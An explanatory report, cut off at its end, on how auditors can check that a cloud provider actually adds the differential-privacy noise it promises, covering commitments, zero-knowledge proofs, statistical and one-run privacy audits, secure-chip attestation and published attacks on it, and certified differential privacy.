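# Proving that a cloud provider added the privacy noise it promised, without revealing its model or data

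## What is promised, and which tools can check it?

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics or from the outputs of a model trained on people's records. The data holder adds random noise to each answer before releasing it. Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau use the method, and cloud companies sell it as a feature. The guarantee holds only if the data holder adds the noise, and an outsider who sees only the noisy answer cannot tell whether it did. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, Biswas and Cormode (2023) proposed that the data holder publish a cryptographic proof with each answer. Anyone can use the proof to check that the holder computed the answer and drew the noise as promised, without learning the data or the noise.

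A hospital group might keep its patient records with a cloud company that answers researchers' questions, such as "how many women in the database bled heavily after giving birth?", with a blurred count. In a similar real system, the ENACT network, researchers can query health records at 57 American institutions. Its software adds or subtracts up to 10 from every patient count and then rounds to the nearest 5, as Samayamuthu, Kravchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*.

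In the cloud version, the company is the provider. It holds the data, computes the answer and makes the proof. The researchers are its users, and the patients are the data subjects, whom the noise protects. The verifier is whoever checks the company's work, which may be an auditor, perhaps a regulator or the hospital group itself.

The provider has a reason to cheat, because its users want accurate answers and noise makes answers worse. Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms*, warn that a curator may secretly use an "overly-accurate mechanism". The patients bear the harm and have no way to notice it. Biswas and Cormode worry that the provider could instead bias the result towards an answer it prefers and blame the discrepancy on the noise.

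### How much noise, and what it buys

A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε caps how much one person's record can shift the odds of any output. The number δ is an allowance for rare outputs that break the cap, and it has to be tiny. ENACT's rule, which Samayamuthu and colleagues do not present as differentially private, shows why. Suppose a snooper knows that the true count is 103 if one particular woman is in the data and 102 if she isn't. A count of 102 can shift to 112 at most, which rounds to 110. A count of 103 can reach 113, which rounds to 115, so an answer of 115 reveals that she is in the data. If the software picks every whole-number shift with equal probability, that happens in one query out of 21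 when she is in the data, so δ is at least 1/21, or about 4.8%. Medical studies that report δ often set it between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, according to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026).

The noise an answer needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change the exact answer. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose probability density falls off as e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b equals the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, a count needs b = 2. If the true count is 130, about 95% of the answers fall between 124 and 136. If one of the women had stayed out of the database, the count would have been 129 and the probability curve would have shifted left by 1. At any given answer, the heights of the two curves differ by a factor of at most e^(1/2), about 1.65, which is the limit in the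 definition for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.

The Gaussian mechanism draws noise from a normal distribution instead. *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) gives the required standard deviation as σ ≥ (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where Δ is the sensitivity. This formula applies only for ε below 1. Mohammadi and colleagues give the same formula without that condition, although many of the studies they review use an ε of 5 to 10.

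For a single count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ ≈ 9.7, while Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only 2.8. Gaussian noise is better when a release contains many numbers. If one record can change each of 100 counts by 1, Laplace noise is scaled to the sum of the changes, 100, and needs a standard deviation of about 283. Gaussian noise is scaled to their Euclidean length, 10, so σ ≈ 97 is enough. DP-SGD, the training method that caps each example's influence and adds noise to every update, uses Gaussian noise because model training releases a long vector at every step.

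Every further answer from the same data weakens the guarantee. Under basic composition the ε values add up, and so do the δ values, so ten counts at ε = 0.5 each give a total of ε = 5. A snooper who asks the same question ten times can average out much of the noise, reducing its standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.9. To keep the total at 0.5, the provider would have to answer each question with ε = 0.05, which means noise of scale 20. For long series, sharper accounting gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

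Providers therefore fix a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε of all their answers. Clean Rooms, a service from the cloud company AWS that lets firms query one another's tables, uses such a budget. Under AWS's *Differential privacy policy*, each query uses up part of the budget, and when none is left the querying party must stop until the data's owner raises or refreshes it. The owner can also have the budget renew every month, but AWS warns that this allows "arbitrary amounts of information" to leak about rows that users keep querying.

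To see what a given ε means for a patient, suppose an attacker starts with even odds on whether she is in the data, then sees the output and guesses. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the guess is right with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). For δ = 10⁻⁵, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives bounds of 52.50% at ε = 0.1 and 73.11% at ε = 1. (The paper uses these figures to benchmark PAC privacy, an alternative guarantee that scales the noise to how much the output varies over random draws of the data.) Most attackers do not start at even odds. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the general bound for δ = 0, in which the output can multiply the attacker's starting odds by at most e^ε. The table applies this bound to attackers who start at 50% and 1%.

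| Total ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures are upper limits, and real attackers usually do worse. Even so, the ten harmless-looking counts above raise the limit from 62% to 99%. The last row is also a real setting, since Clean Rooms accepts any whole-number ε from 1 to 20, according to AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput* page. A provider can therefore keep a promise of ε = 20 while guaranteeing almost no privacy to the people in the data.

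Keeping a strict privacy promise makes a model perform worse, so a provider may be tempted to advertise the promise and skip the noise to offer a better product. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model whose AUC (the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) fell from 89.7% without noise to 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and 84.0% at ε = 0.5. Language models can lose far more performance. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a small LLaMA model scored 0.795 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another after ordinary fine-tuning, but 0.462 after fine-tuning at ε = 3.

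Honest providers can also break the promise through bugs. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the guarantees. Users can't tell malice from a bug by looking at the output, and they may not notice either, because a reported count of 131 is plausible with noise of scale 2, noise of scale 0.2 or no noise. The provider can't settle the question by publishing the noise, because anyone could then subtract it.

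### Commitments

The provider needs to fix its hidden numbers without revealing them, which it can do with a commitment. A commitment is a short string that prevents the provider from changing a value later, and publishing the string doesn't reveal the value.

Biswas and Cormode use Pedersen commitments. In a version with toy numbers, everyone agrees on the public numbers 2, 3 and 23. To commit to a value x, the provider picks a secret random r from 0 to 10 and publishes the remainder when 2^x · 3^r is divided by 23. Let x = 1 stand for a patient who has the condition. If r = 3, the product is 54 and the commitment is 8.

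The number 8 hides the record completely, because 3^10 also leaves a remainder of 8, so the same commitment could contain x = 0 with r = 10. The commitment binds the provider only as long as the provider cannot find this other opening. With numbers this small, anyone can find it by trial. Real systems use groups with around 2^256 elements, where no known method on an ordinary computer could find another opening in a practical amount of time.

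Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. A second patient with x = 1 and r = 6 gets the commitment 9. The product of the two patients' commitments is 8 · 9 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23, and 3 is the commitment to x = 2 with r = 9. A verifier with only the patients' commitments can therefore compute a commitment to the total of their values. If the provider publishes its commitments before the first question arrives, it cannot swap records afterwards to suit the answer.

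### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing anything else about them. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) considers a cloud provider that must prove it added noise, and writes the statement as C(x; w) = y. Here C is a public computation, x and y are its public input and output, and w is the witness, the hidden values that make the equation true. For a noisy count, the witness is the patients' records and the noise.

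Suppose the provider made the commitment 8 from x = 0 and r = 10, and wants to show that it can open 8 as a commitment to 0 without revealing r, the witness. Remainders are again taken modulo 23, and exponents are added modulo 11.

1. The provider picks a random k, say 4, and sends a = 3^4, which leaves 12.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 2.
3. The provider sends z = k + c·r = 24, which wraps to 2.

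The verifier then checks that 3^z equals a · 8^c. Both sides leave 9, and the verifier accepts.

An honest provider always passes, since 3^(k + c·r) is the same thing as 3^k · (3^r)^c. This property is completeness.

Soundness means that a provider making a false claim fails except with negligible probability. Suppose a provider has fixed a and could answer two different challenges, say 2 with z = 2 and 5 with z = 10. Dividing the difference of the answers by the difference of the challenges, modulo 11, gives r = 10, so the provider already knew the witness. A provider that does not know r can prepare for at most one challenge, so with 11 possible challenges it can cheat successfully one time in 11. Real systems have so many possible challenges that this chance is negligible. The formal definition in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses the same idea.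 It requires that an algorithm able to rewind a prover and challenge it again can compute the witness from any prover that succeeds often enough.

The remaining property is zero knowledge. Anyone can produce a convincing exchange without knowing r by choosing c and z first and then computing the a that fits. A record of the exchange therefore cannot contain anything useful about r, at least when the verifier picks its challenge at random as it should.

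This ability to fake one side also lets the provider prove that a commitment contains 0 or 1 without disclosing which. The provider runs a real proof for the true value and a faked one for the other, and the verifier checks that the two challenges add up to the one it sent. The provider can choose only one of the two challenges in advance. Biswas and Cormode build this check into their protocol. Without it, a provider could enter 50 for a single patient, the sensitivity of the count would no longer be 1, and noise of scale 2 would not protect that patient.

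So far the verifier has to be present to send a challenge, which is awkward when thousands of users each want to check an answer. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider computes the challenge itself, as a cryptographic hash of the statement and its opening message a. It cannot pick a to suit the challenge, because any change to a produces a new and unpredictable hash. The proof becomes a file that anyone can verify at any time, which is why Repetto and colleagues chose non-interactive proofs. But the provider can now privately try different opening messages until one produces a favourable hash. In the toy example a cheat would need about 11 attempts, so real systems make the number of possible challenges too large to search. Private retries would be a far more serious problem if the same hash also decided the noise, because the small draws a cheating provider would look for are not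 rare.

### Circuits

Proving that a provider ran a database query or a neural network correctly takes much more than proving that a commitment opens to zero. For these larger computations, proof systems need the work written as a circuit of additions and multiplications over a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. Suppose the prime is 101 and three patients have records b₁, b₂ and b₃, each either 0 or 1. The circuit for their noisy count has the equation bᵢ · (bᵢ − 1) = 0 for each patient, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and the equation b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + e = y, where e is the noise and y is the published answer. If the records are 1, 0 and 1 and the noise is −1, which wraps around to 100, then y = 1. The verifier sees y but not the other four numbers, which are called the witness.

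A usable circuit must also tie the witness to something the provider fixed beforehand, or the provider could make up three patients. Repetto and colleagues do this for their noise settings with a circuit that hashes the hidden settings and compares the result with a hash the provider published earlier. Operations other than addition and multiplication, such as comparisons or the logarithm in a textbook recipe for Laplace noise, must be built from many small steps, each of which makes the proof slower to produce.

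A bigger flaw in the small circuit above is that its equations don't require the noise e to be random. They only force the published answer to equal the true count plus e, so a provider that sets e = 0 satisfies all of them and gets a valid proof for an answer with no noise.

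## Can the promise be checked without a cryptographic proof?

A proof that also forces the noise to be random is complicated, and a verifier can try two simpler checks first. It can test the service on data it made up, or rely on a secure chip that signs a statement identifying the program the provider is running.

### One noisy answer is too little

Suppose the verifier fills a test database with invented patients, 130 of whom have the condition, and asks for the count. The provider has promised ε = 0.5, so it should add Laplace noise of scale 2 and round to a whole number. If it replies 131, the verifier learns little. An honest provider gives that reply about 15% of the time, and one that secretly uses noise of scale 1 (ε = 1) gives it about 19% of the time. The reply is only 1.25 times as likely to come from the dishonest provider, which is very weak evidence of cheating. Even a reply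 of exactly 130 wouldn't prove cheating, because an honest provider gives it 22% of the time.

Collecting more answers helps the verifier detect a shortfall in the noise, but the evidence builds slowly. If the provider uses noise of scale 1 instead of the promised 2, the verifier needs about 25 answers on average before they are 100 times as likely under scale 1 as under scale 2. If the provider reduces the noise by only a tenth, to scale 1.8, the verifier needs nearly 900 answers to reach the same ratio. This test works only with invented data, because on the real records the verifier doesn't know the true count and every repeated question uses up privacy budget.

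### Turning an attack into a bound on ε

A privacy audit organises such tests around the definition of differential privacy. The auditor runs the provider's program many times on a dataset that contains one particular record, and many times on the same dataset without it. After each run an attacker looks at the output and guesses whether the record was in, which is called a membership attack. Let α be the share of runs without the record in which the attacker wrongly guesses "in", and β the share of runs with the record in which it wrongly guesses "out". The outputs that make the attacker guess "in" form one of the sets S in the definition, so differential privacy requires

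1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ,

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ) / α).

If an attacker makes few mistakes, ε must be large. The auditor sees only a limited number of runs, so it replaces the measured error rates with cautious upper limits before using the formula.

In the earlier count, without the rounding, one woman's record changes the true answer from 129 to 130, and the best attacker guesses "in" whenever the noisy answer is 130 or more. With noise of scale 2, it guesses "in" in 50% of the runs with her record and 30% of the runs without it, a ratio of 1.65, or e^0.5. From 1,000 runs of each kind, the auditor can typically conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.34, which is compatible with the promised 0.5. If the provider secretly uses noise of scale 0.2, the attacker wrongly guesses "in" only about 3 times in 1,000, and the auditor can conclude that ε is at least 4, which clearly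 breaks the promise.

If the provider adds no noise at all, the attacker never errs and the true ε is infinite. Yet the same 2,000 runs support only the conclusion that ε is at least 5.6, because 1,000 runs without a mistake don't rule out an error rate of 0.3%. In *UniAud* (2025), a framework for auditing private training, the number of observations likewise limits the bound, even when every guess is right.

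### Auditing a model in one training run

Running a count 2,000 times takes little compute, but training a model 2,000 times can be prohibitively expensive. The classic audit needs hundreds or thousands of training runs to give a meaningful bound, according to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025). In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski proved that a single run can be enough for a valid bound.

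An auditor can prepare many test examples, called canaries, and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After one training run, an attacker guesses the coin flips and may abstain where it is unsure. Because the coin makes the odds even, the attacker guesses right at most 88% of the time if the training has ε = 2. Getting 75 of 100 guesses right points to an ε of about 1.1, and the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.7.

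Keinan and his co-authors tested how close such bounds come to the true ε. They audited DP-SGD with a true ε of 2 and gave the auditor as much access as it could want, letting it insert artificial updates of its own design and observe every intermediate model. Over 200 experiments with 100 guesses each, the average bound was 0.49 when each canary had its own model parameter and 0.62 when eight canaries shared one. A provider that had promised ε = 0.5 but delivered 2 would, on average, have passed the audit with one canary per parameter.

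Part of the gap comes from the small number of guesses, but Keinan and colleagues also proved that for some programs no attacker can close it. In one of their examples, a program picks a person at random and publishes her whole record. It gives no differential privacy, but an auditor with thousands of canaries learns nothing about nearly all of them. Another program rarely publishes the entire dataset and otherwise publishes nothing, so a single run will probably miss the leak.

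For database answers, the most important case is an exact count released with no noise. If the auditor flips 1,000 coins and the provider returns the true total, 503, the attacker's guesses about individual coins are barely better than chance. A one-run audit therefore can't catch a provider that releases one exact count, although the classic audit catches it immediately. A proposed remedy is to tell the attacker each coin's true value after it guesses that coin, so that it can subtract the known coins from the total. In a simplified, single-step version of DP-SGD, this gave higher bounds than the ordinary one-run audit.

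Other researchers have strengthened the attacks. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), a better membership attack raised the bounds by up to 3 times for image classifiers that the researchers trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, obtained bounds close to the true value for several private algorithms, including (ε, δ) ones for which they say all earlier one-run methods fell short. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, point out that reducing each canary to a yes-or-no guess discards information. They instead add up the raw signals, whose sum roughly follows a normal distribution, and get tighter bounds from one run. Their results for DP-SGD assume the auditor can see inside the training, which a provider may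 not allow.

### Why a clean audit settles little

When the audit's lower bound on ε comes out above the promised value, the auditor has caught a violation, with only the small chance of error that the confidence level allows. When it comes out below, the provider may have added the noise, the attack may have been weak, or the auditor may have chosen records that the program happens to protect well. A better attack could later raise the bound on the same model. The audit can't give an upper limit on ε, which is what the provider promised. Keinan and colleagues hope that knowing the limits will keep audits from becoming a "fig leaf for algorithms with poor privacy guarantees".

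Audits work best for finding accidental bugs, when nobody is trying to fool the auditor. Cebere and colleagues found their 13 violations in open-source libraries, and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) includes a case study in which an audit found flawed implementations of private algorithms. A provider that wants to cheat might keep its promise on the auditor's data but break it on the patients' records.

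In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Zoë Ruha Bell, Anvith Thudi and colleagues proved that an auditor with realistic computing power cannot verify differential privacy just by submitting inputs and inspecting outputs. For every differentially private training algorithm, there is another that leaks its training data to anyone who knows a secret. The auditor cannot tell the two apart, even if it submits as many datasets and inspects as many of the resulting models as its computing power allows. The same holds for a service that lets users query a finished model.

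The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that someone with a secret key can sign messages with signatures that anyone can check and nobody else can forge. Few cryptographers doubt this, and anyone who relies on secure chips already accepts it, because the chips' reports are digitally signed.

The theorem shows that such a service is possible, but it is not evidence that any company runs one. It also applies only to verifiers who can see nothing beyond inputs and outputs. Bell, Thudi and their co-authors take it as a reason to use interactive proofs, and offer a certificate for training that takes about 3 hours for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Secure hardware is another way to look inside, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

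### What a secure chip can attest

Secure hardware is the main practical alternative to proofs. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it. On request, the processor signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

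A verifier compares the signed hash with the hash of published source code. If they match, the verifier knows which program the provider loaded, and anyone can read the code to see whether it adds noise. The program runs as ordinary compiled code, so nobody has to write a circuit.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, lists what the verifier must trust: AMD, the firmware in its chips, and standard cryptography. The verifier need not trust anything else in the provider's cloud. The guide also notes that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If one of the buggy libraries that Cebere and colleagues found had been running on such a chip, the attestation would still have been valid.

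Google uses this method to show outsiders that it adds noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design in which phones send encrypted data to Google's servers for statistics. According to the paper, Google could previously either have each phone add its own noise, which makes the total far too noisy, or ask users to trust the company to add it honestly. Google first used the design in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to find popular words missing from the dictionary (Google Research, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*).

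Since 2025 the company has also used it to study how people use AI features. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Google wanted to know what people record, such as business meetings or notes to themselves, without reading the transcripts. For users who have opted in, the system works like this:

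1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the ε and δ they must use, and how many times they may use it.
2. A key-management program, itself running in secure hardware, holds the decryption keys. Before uploading anything, the phone checks this program's attestation and checks that both the program and the policy appear in a public log.
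3. The key-management program hands the keys only to programs that the policy lists, after checking their attestations.
4. Inside the secure hardware, Google's language model Gemma sorts the transcripts by topic. Another program counts the topics and adds the noise, and only the noisy counts come out.

Google can change the question it asks Gemma at any time, but even a question designed to single out one person does little harm, because the system adds the noise afterwards. To protect the privacy budget, the key-management program records which uploads Google has already used and keeps the record in the same memory as the keys (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). If Google wiped the record to start afresh, it would lose the keys too. Clean Rooms offers no comparable protection, because the data's owner can refresh the budget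 at will.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the ε = 1 for the published chart of Recorder topics as a guarantee for each user, but Cheu and colleagues write in the more detailed paper that the system currently protects each upload. Someone who uploads ten transcripts would get weaker protection than ε = 1 unless Google schedules the uploads so that each person sends only one in a given period. An attestation can't show whether each user gets ε = 1, because it covers the code and its settings but not the schedule.

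The paper also assumes that the chip maker and Google don't collude. It does not rule out side channels, which are indirect leaks through things like a program's running time or the length of encrypted messages.

### Attacks on the chips

A harder problem is that the provider has physical access to the servers. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which someone with such access installs a small device next to a server's memory. TEE.fail defeated the newest protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel (2025) acknowledged that attackers could use WireTap and Battering RAM against the keys that sign attestations. A provider with such a key could falsely attest that it is running the program that adds the noise.

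Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix for TEE.fail. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel stood by an earlier statement to the same effect and advised users to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected. When the attack came out, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of its use outside the laboratory.

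*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks largely to the way current chips encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change, and adds that tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better. Physical security is a reasonable defence against intruders and rogue technicians, but it does little for a patient who suspects the provider that controls it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a stronger attack that requires parts costing $159 and one brief visit to the server. On Intel's system, the researchers ran their own code and obtained a valid attestation that identified it as a trusted program. A provider with the same equipment could pass off a program that adds no noise as the approved one. The researchers told both manufacturers before publishing.

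Some flaws can be exploited without physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in AMD's chips that let a malicious cloud host forge attestations through software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD considers software flaws in scope, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released or scheduled fixes for a memory-routing flaw. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also lists fixes for an attack that needs physical access, even though AMD considers that attack out of scope.

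Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that a user can check the attestation of a genuine machine and still be connected to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

Google no longer wants to depend on secure chips alone. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding flaws in them. In Google's newer system, phones encrypt their data so that the servers can add up the messages without decrypting any individual message. Small committees of phones then help decrypt the total, which already includes the noise. If the chip's security fails, the individual messages stay encrypted. The system works for sums, and Gascón and Raykova are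 still looking for ways to extend it to other computations.

The table compares audits and attestation with proofs of the kind that the rest of the report describes.

| | Statistical audit | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier trusts | The provider runs the same program in the test as in the real service | The chip maker, its firmware, and everyone who can get at the server | Standard cryptography, and a proof statement that really requires random noise |
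| What the verifier learns | A lower limit on ε, which can expose a broken promise but can't confirm a kept one | Which program the provider loaded, bugs included | That the provider computed the answer and the noise as the statement requires |
| What it costs | Between one training run and thousands | Servers with secure processors, running ordinary code | About 3 hours for a small classifier that trains in under 20 seconds, and more for larger models |

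## What exactly does the proof have to state?

The small circuit for a noisy count expresses the statement "I know a number z such that the published answer equals the exact answer plus z". This is true of any published answer. For example, if the exact count is 130 and the provider publishes 5,000, then z is 4,870.

Let D be the database, f the query, y the published answer and z the noise. A useful statement has to specify which database the provider used, how much noise it had promised to add, and how it got z. The equation y = f(D) + z alone specifies none of these.

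### Building the statement

The provider has to commit to D before the query arrives. With Pedersen commitments, the verifier can then itself compute a commitment to the exact count f(D), as in the toy example above.

The proof's guarantee depends on who makes these commitments. In Biswas and Cormode's protocol, each person commits to their own record, so the provider can't drop or alter a record unnoticed. Bell and colleagues let the provider commit to the whole database. They warn that unless the provider also proves that the committed values form a proper database, the verifier knows only that each answer is some fixed number plus the right noise. The verifier can demand this extra proof later if it becomes suspicious, but the proof covers only the format of the records, so a provider could pass it with invented patients. A hospital group could avoid the problem by publishing the commitments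 itself before it uploads anything.

The query and the noise distribution should be public. Otherwise the provider could truthfully prove that it drew noise from a distribution far too narrow to protect anyone. For counts, Bell and colleagues use binomial noise, which is the number of heads in N fair coin flips minus N/2. For small ε, N ≥ 8 ln(2/δ)/ε² flips are enough. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ that means 391 flips, and using 392 keeps the noise a whole number. Its standard deviation is 9.9, almost the same as the 9.7 that Gaussian noise needs.

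Under PAC privacy the right amount of noise depends on the data, so the provider can't simply publish it. Repetto and colleagues have the provider publish a hash of the noise settings instead, with a proof that it computed them by an agreed recipe. A second proof shows that the provider used the hashed settings to turn a random seed into noise. Neither proof covers the seed's origin. In their implementation the verifier supplies the seed, which stops the provider from choosing convenient noise. But if the verifier asks the same question twice, it receives m + σs₁ and m + σs₂, where m is the exact answer and σ the hidden scale. It knows both seeds, s₁ and s₂, so it can solve for m.

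The noise value z is the hardest part of the statement, because randomness is a property of how a number is generated. With 392 coins, an honest provider draws z = 0 about 4% of the time, and no equation on z can distinguish that 0 from one a dishonest provider chose. The statement therefore has to cover how z was generated, and that process has to include an input the provider doesn't control.

Bell and colleagues call their solution a random variable commitment. The provider and the verifier exchange messages that produce a commitment to z. The verifier can then trust that z came from the agreed distribution, but only the provider knows its value. Both sides contribute random coins. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), which has users randomize their own data before sending it to a server, explains why neither side should pick all the coins.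 A user who did could bias the report, and a server that did could work out the user's data.

The provider then publishes y and opens only the commitment to the sum. In the toy example above, the commitment to a total of 2 patients, with r = 9, was 3. If the noise is z = 1 with r = 1, its commitment is 6. The verifier multiplies 3 by 6 and gets 18. The provider publishes y = 3 and the summed r = 10, and the verifier checks that 2³ · 3¹⁰ also leaves 18. This confirms the sum without revealing to the verifier that y consists of 2 patients and 1 unit of noise.

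| Part of the statement | Public | Witness | What the provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A commitment to D, older than the query | D and the randomness in its commitment | Make up a database that fits the answer |
| Query | f | The exact answer f(D) | Answer a different question |
| Noise distribution | For example, 392 fair coins minus 196 | Nothing, unless the settings depend on the data | Use too little noise |
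| Noise value | A commitment to z and the messages that produced it | z and the randomness in its commitment | Choose z = 0 |
| Sum | y and the opening of the combined commitment | f(D) and z as separate numbers | Publish an unrelated number |

The words "I know" are also necessary, because the toy commitment 8 has an opening to 0 whatever value the provider put inside. The proof therefore has to show that the provider knows such an opening, not just that one exists. This property is called knowledge soundness.

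The same statement works for models. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* replaces the exact count with a trained model's weights, and the single noise value with committed noise for the weights.

### Certifying a random answer

Ordinary soundness says that a verifier almost never accepts a false statement. That doesn't fit a noisy count, because no single answer is false: 131 is a possible result, and so is 112. Bell and colleagues therefore define soundness by comparing probability distributions. Their certified probabilistic mechanism is a protocol for a random procedure M, such as "count, then add binomial noise", run on a secret input. It ends with either an answer or a rejection, and it has three properties:

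- Correctness: if both sides are honest, the answer follows exactly the distribution of M.
- Cheating-verifier soundness: whatever the verifier does, it learns nothing beyond the answer, and it can't distort the answer's distribution. It can only make the protocol fail.
- Cheating-prover soundness: if the verifier rejects with probability γ, the result is within total variation distance γ of M, up to a negligible error. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

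Under the last property, the more a provider cheats, the higher its risk of rejection. If a provider tries to publish the exact count every time, its noise is always 0. That puts its noise distribution at distance 0.96 from the promised 392-coin noise, which is 0 only 4% of the time. The verifier must therefore reject at least 96% of its answers.

A provider might instead follow the protocol but refuse to open the sum whenever the noise is above 10 or below −10. The definition can't forbid this, because the provider has to know z to open the sum. But each refusal counts as a rejection, and this would happen in about 29% of queries. Bell and colleagues prove that, in general, a cheating provider can make some answers less likely only by causing more rejections, and it can't make any answer more likely than honest noise would, except by a negligible amount.

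### From rejections to privacy

Patients care about ε and δ, and total variation distance matters only as a way to guarantee them. Certified differential privacy, the second definition of Bell and colleagues, requires an honest provider's answers to stay private even if the verifier cheats, and to be accurate if the verifier is honest. If the provider cheats, the verifier must catch it with probability proportional to the damage. Any certified mechanism for an (ε, δ)-private procedure meets this definition. If the verifier rejects with probability γ, the answers still satisfy differential privacy with the same ε, but δ rises to δ + e^ε · γ.

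A provider that raises δ by δ′ faces rejection with probability at least e^(−ε) · δ′. At ε = 0.5, raising δ by 0.1 carries a risk of rejection of about 6% per query. The risk accumulates over queries, so a provider that skips the noise in a random 1% of its answers has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 queries without a rejection.

The factor e^(−ε) makes the guarantee much weaker when ε is large, and Bell and colleagues show that better analysis can't remove this factor. Suppose that at ε = 5 a group of answers appears 0.5% of the time if a woman is not in the data and 74% of the time if she is. A provider whose database lacks her could refuse to answer whenever the result falls in that group. The verifier would reject only 0.5% of the time, yet anyone who knew of the trick and then saw such an answer could be certain that she was in the data. Even the honest mechanism gives strong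 evidence at that ε, since those answers are 148 times as likely with her as without her. At the ε of 20 that AWS allows, the lower limit on the risk of rejection is too small to protect anyone.

In theory one rejection proves cheating, because an honest provider never causes one. But computers make errors, so Bell and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose a tolerance, then cut the provider off and seek a penalty once rejections exceed it. This tolerance weakens the privacy guarantee. Allowing one rejection in 1,000 at ε = 0.5 could raise δ to about 0.0017, more than 100 times the promised 10⁻⁵.

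### Why the provider can be caught but not stopped

No proof can stop a provider that holds all the records from publishing them. Certified differential privacy guarantees only that a verifier will notice cheating in the answers it checks. If the provider sells a copy of the database, the verifier has no answer to check. To prevent such a leak, no single company can be given the data. Biswas and Cormode also describe a version in which each person splits their record into random-looking shares for two or more servers, and the records stay hidden as long as one server is honest.

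Catching a cheating provider also leaks information. A provider could follow the protocol unless one particular woman is in the database, and send nonsense if she is. When the verifier rejects, everyone who knows the provider's plan learns that she is in the data. Honest behavior never causes a rejection, so a rejection has probability 0 without her and γ with her. No finite ε can bound that ratio, so all of γ has to be added to δ. The guarantee therefore can't be better than (ε, δ + γ), however good the protocol is.

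The definition must also specify which databases it covers. Differential privacy compares what a procedure would do on different databases, but the provider runs it on only one. A provider might plan to leak everything if it held a particular database, but never hold that database. Its procedure would violate differential privacy if judged on all databases, even though the provider has done nothing wrong and no verifier could have noticed. Bell and colleagues therefore hold the provider responsible only for its behaviour on the database it actually has, and compare that with honest behaviour on all the others.

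### The earlier definition

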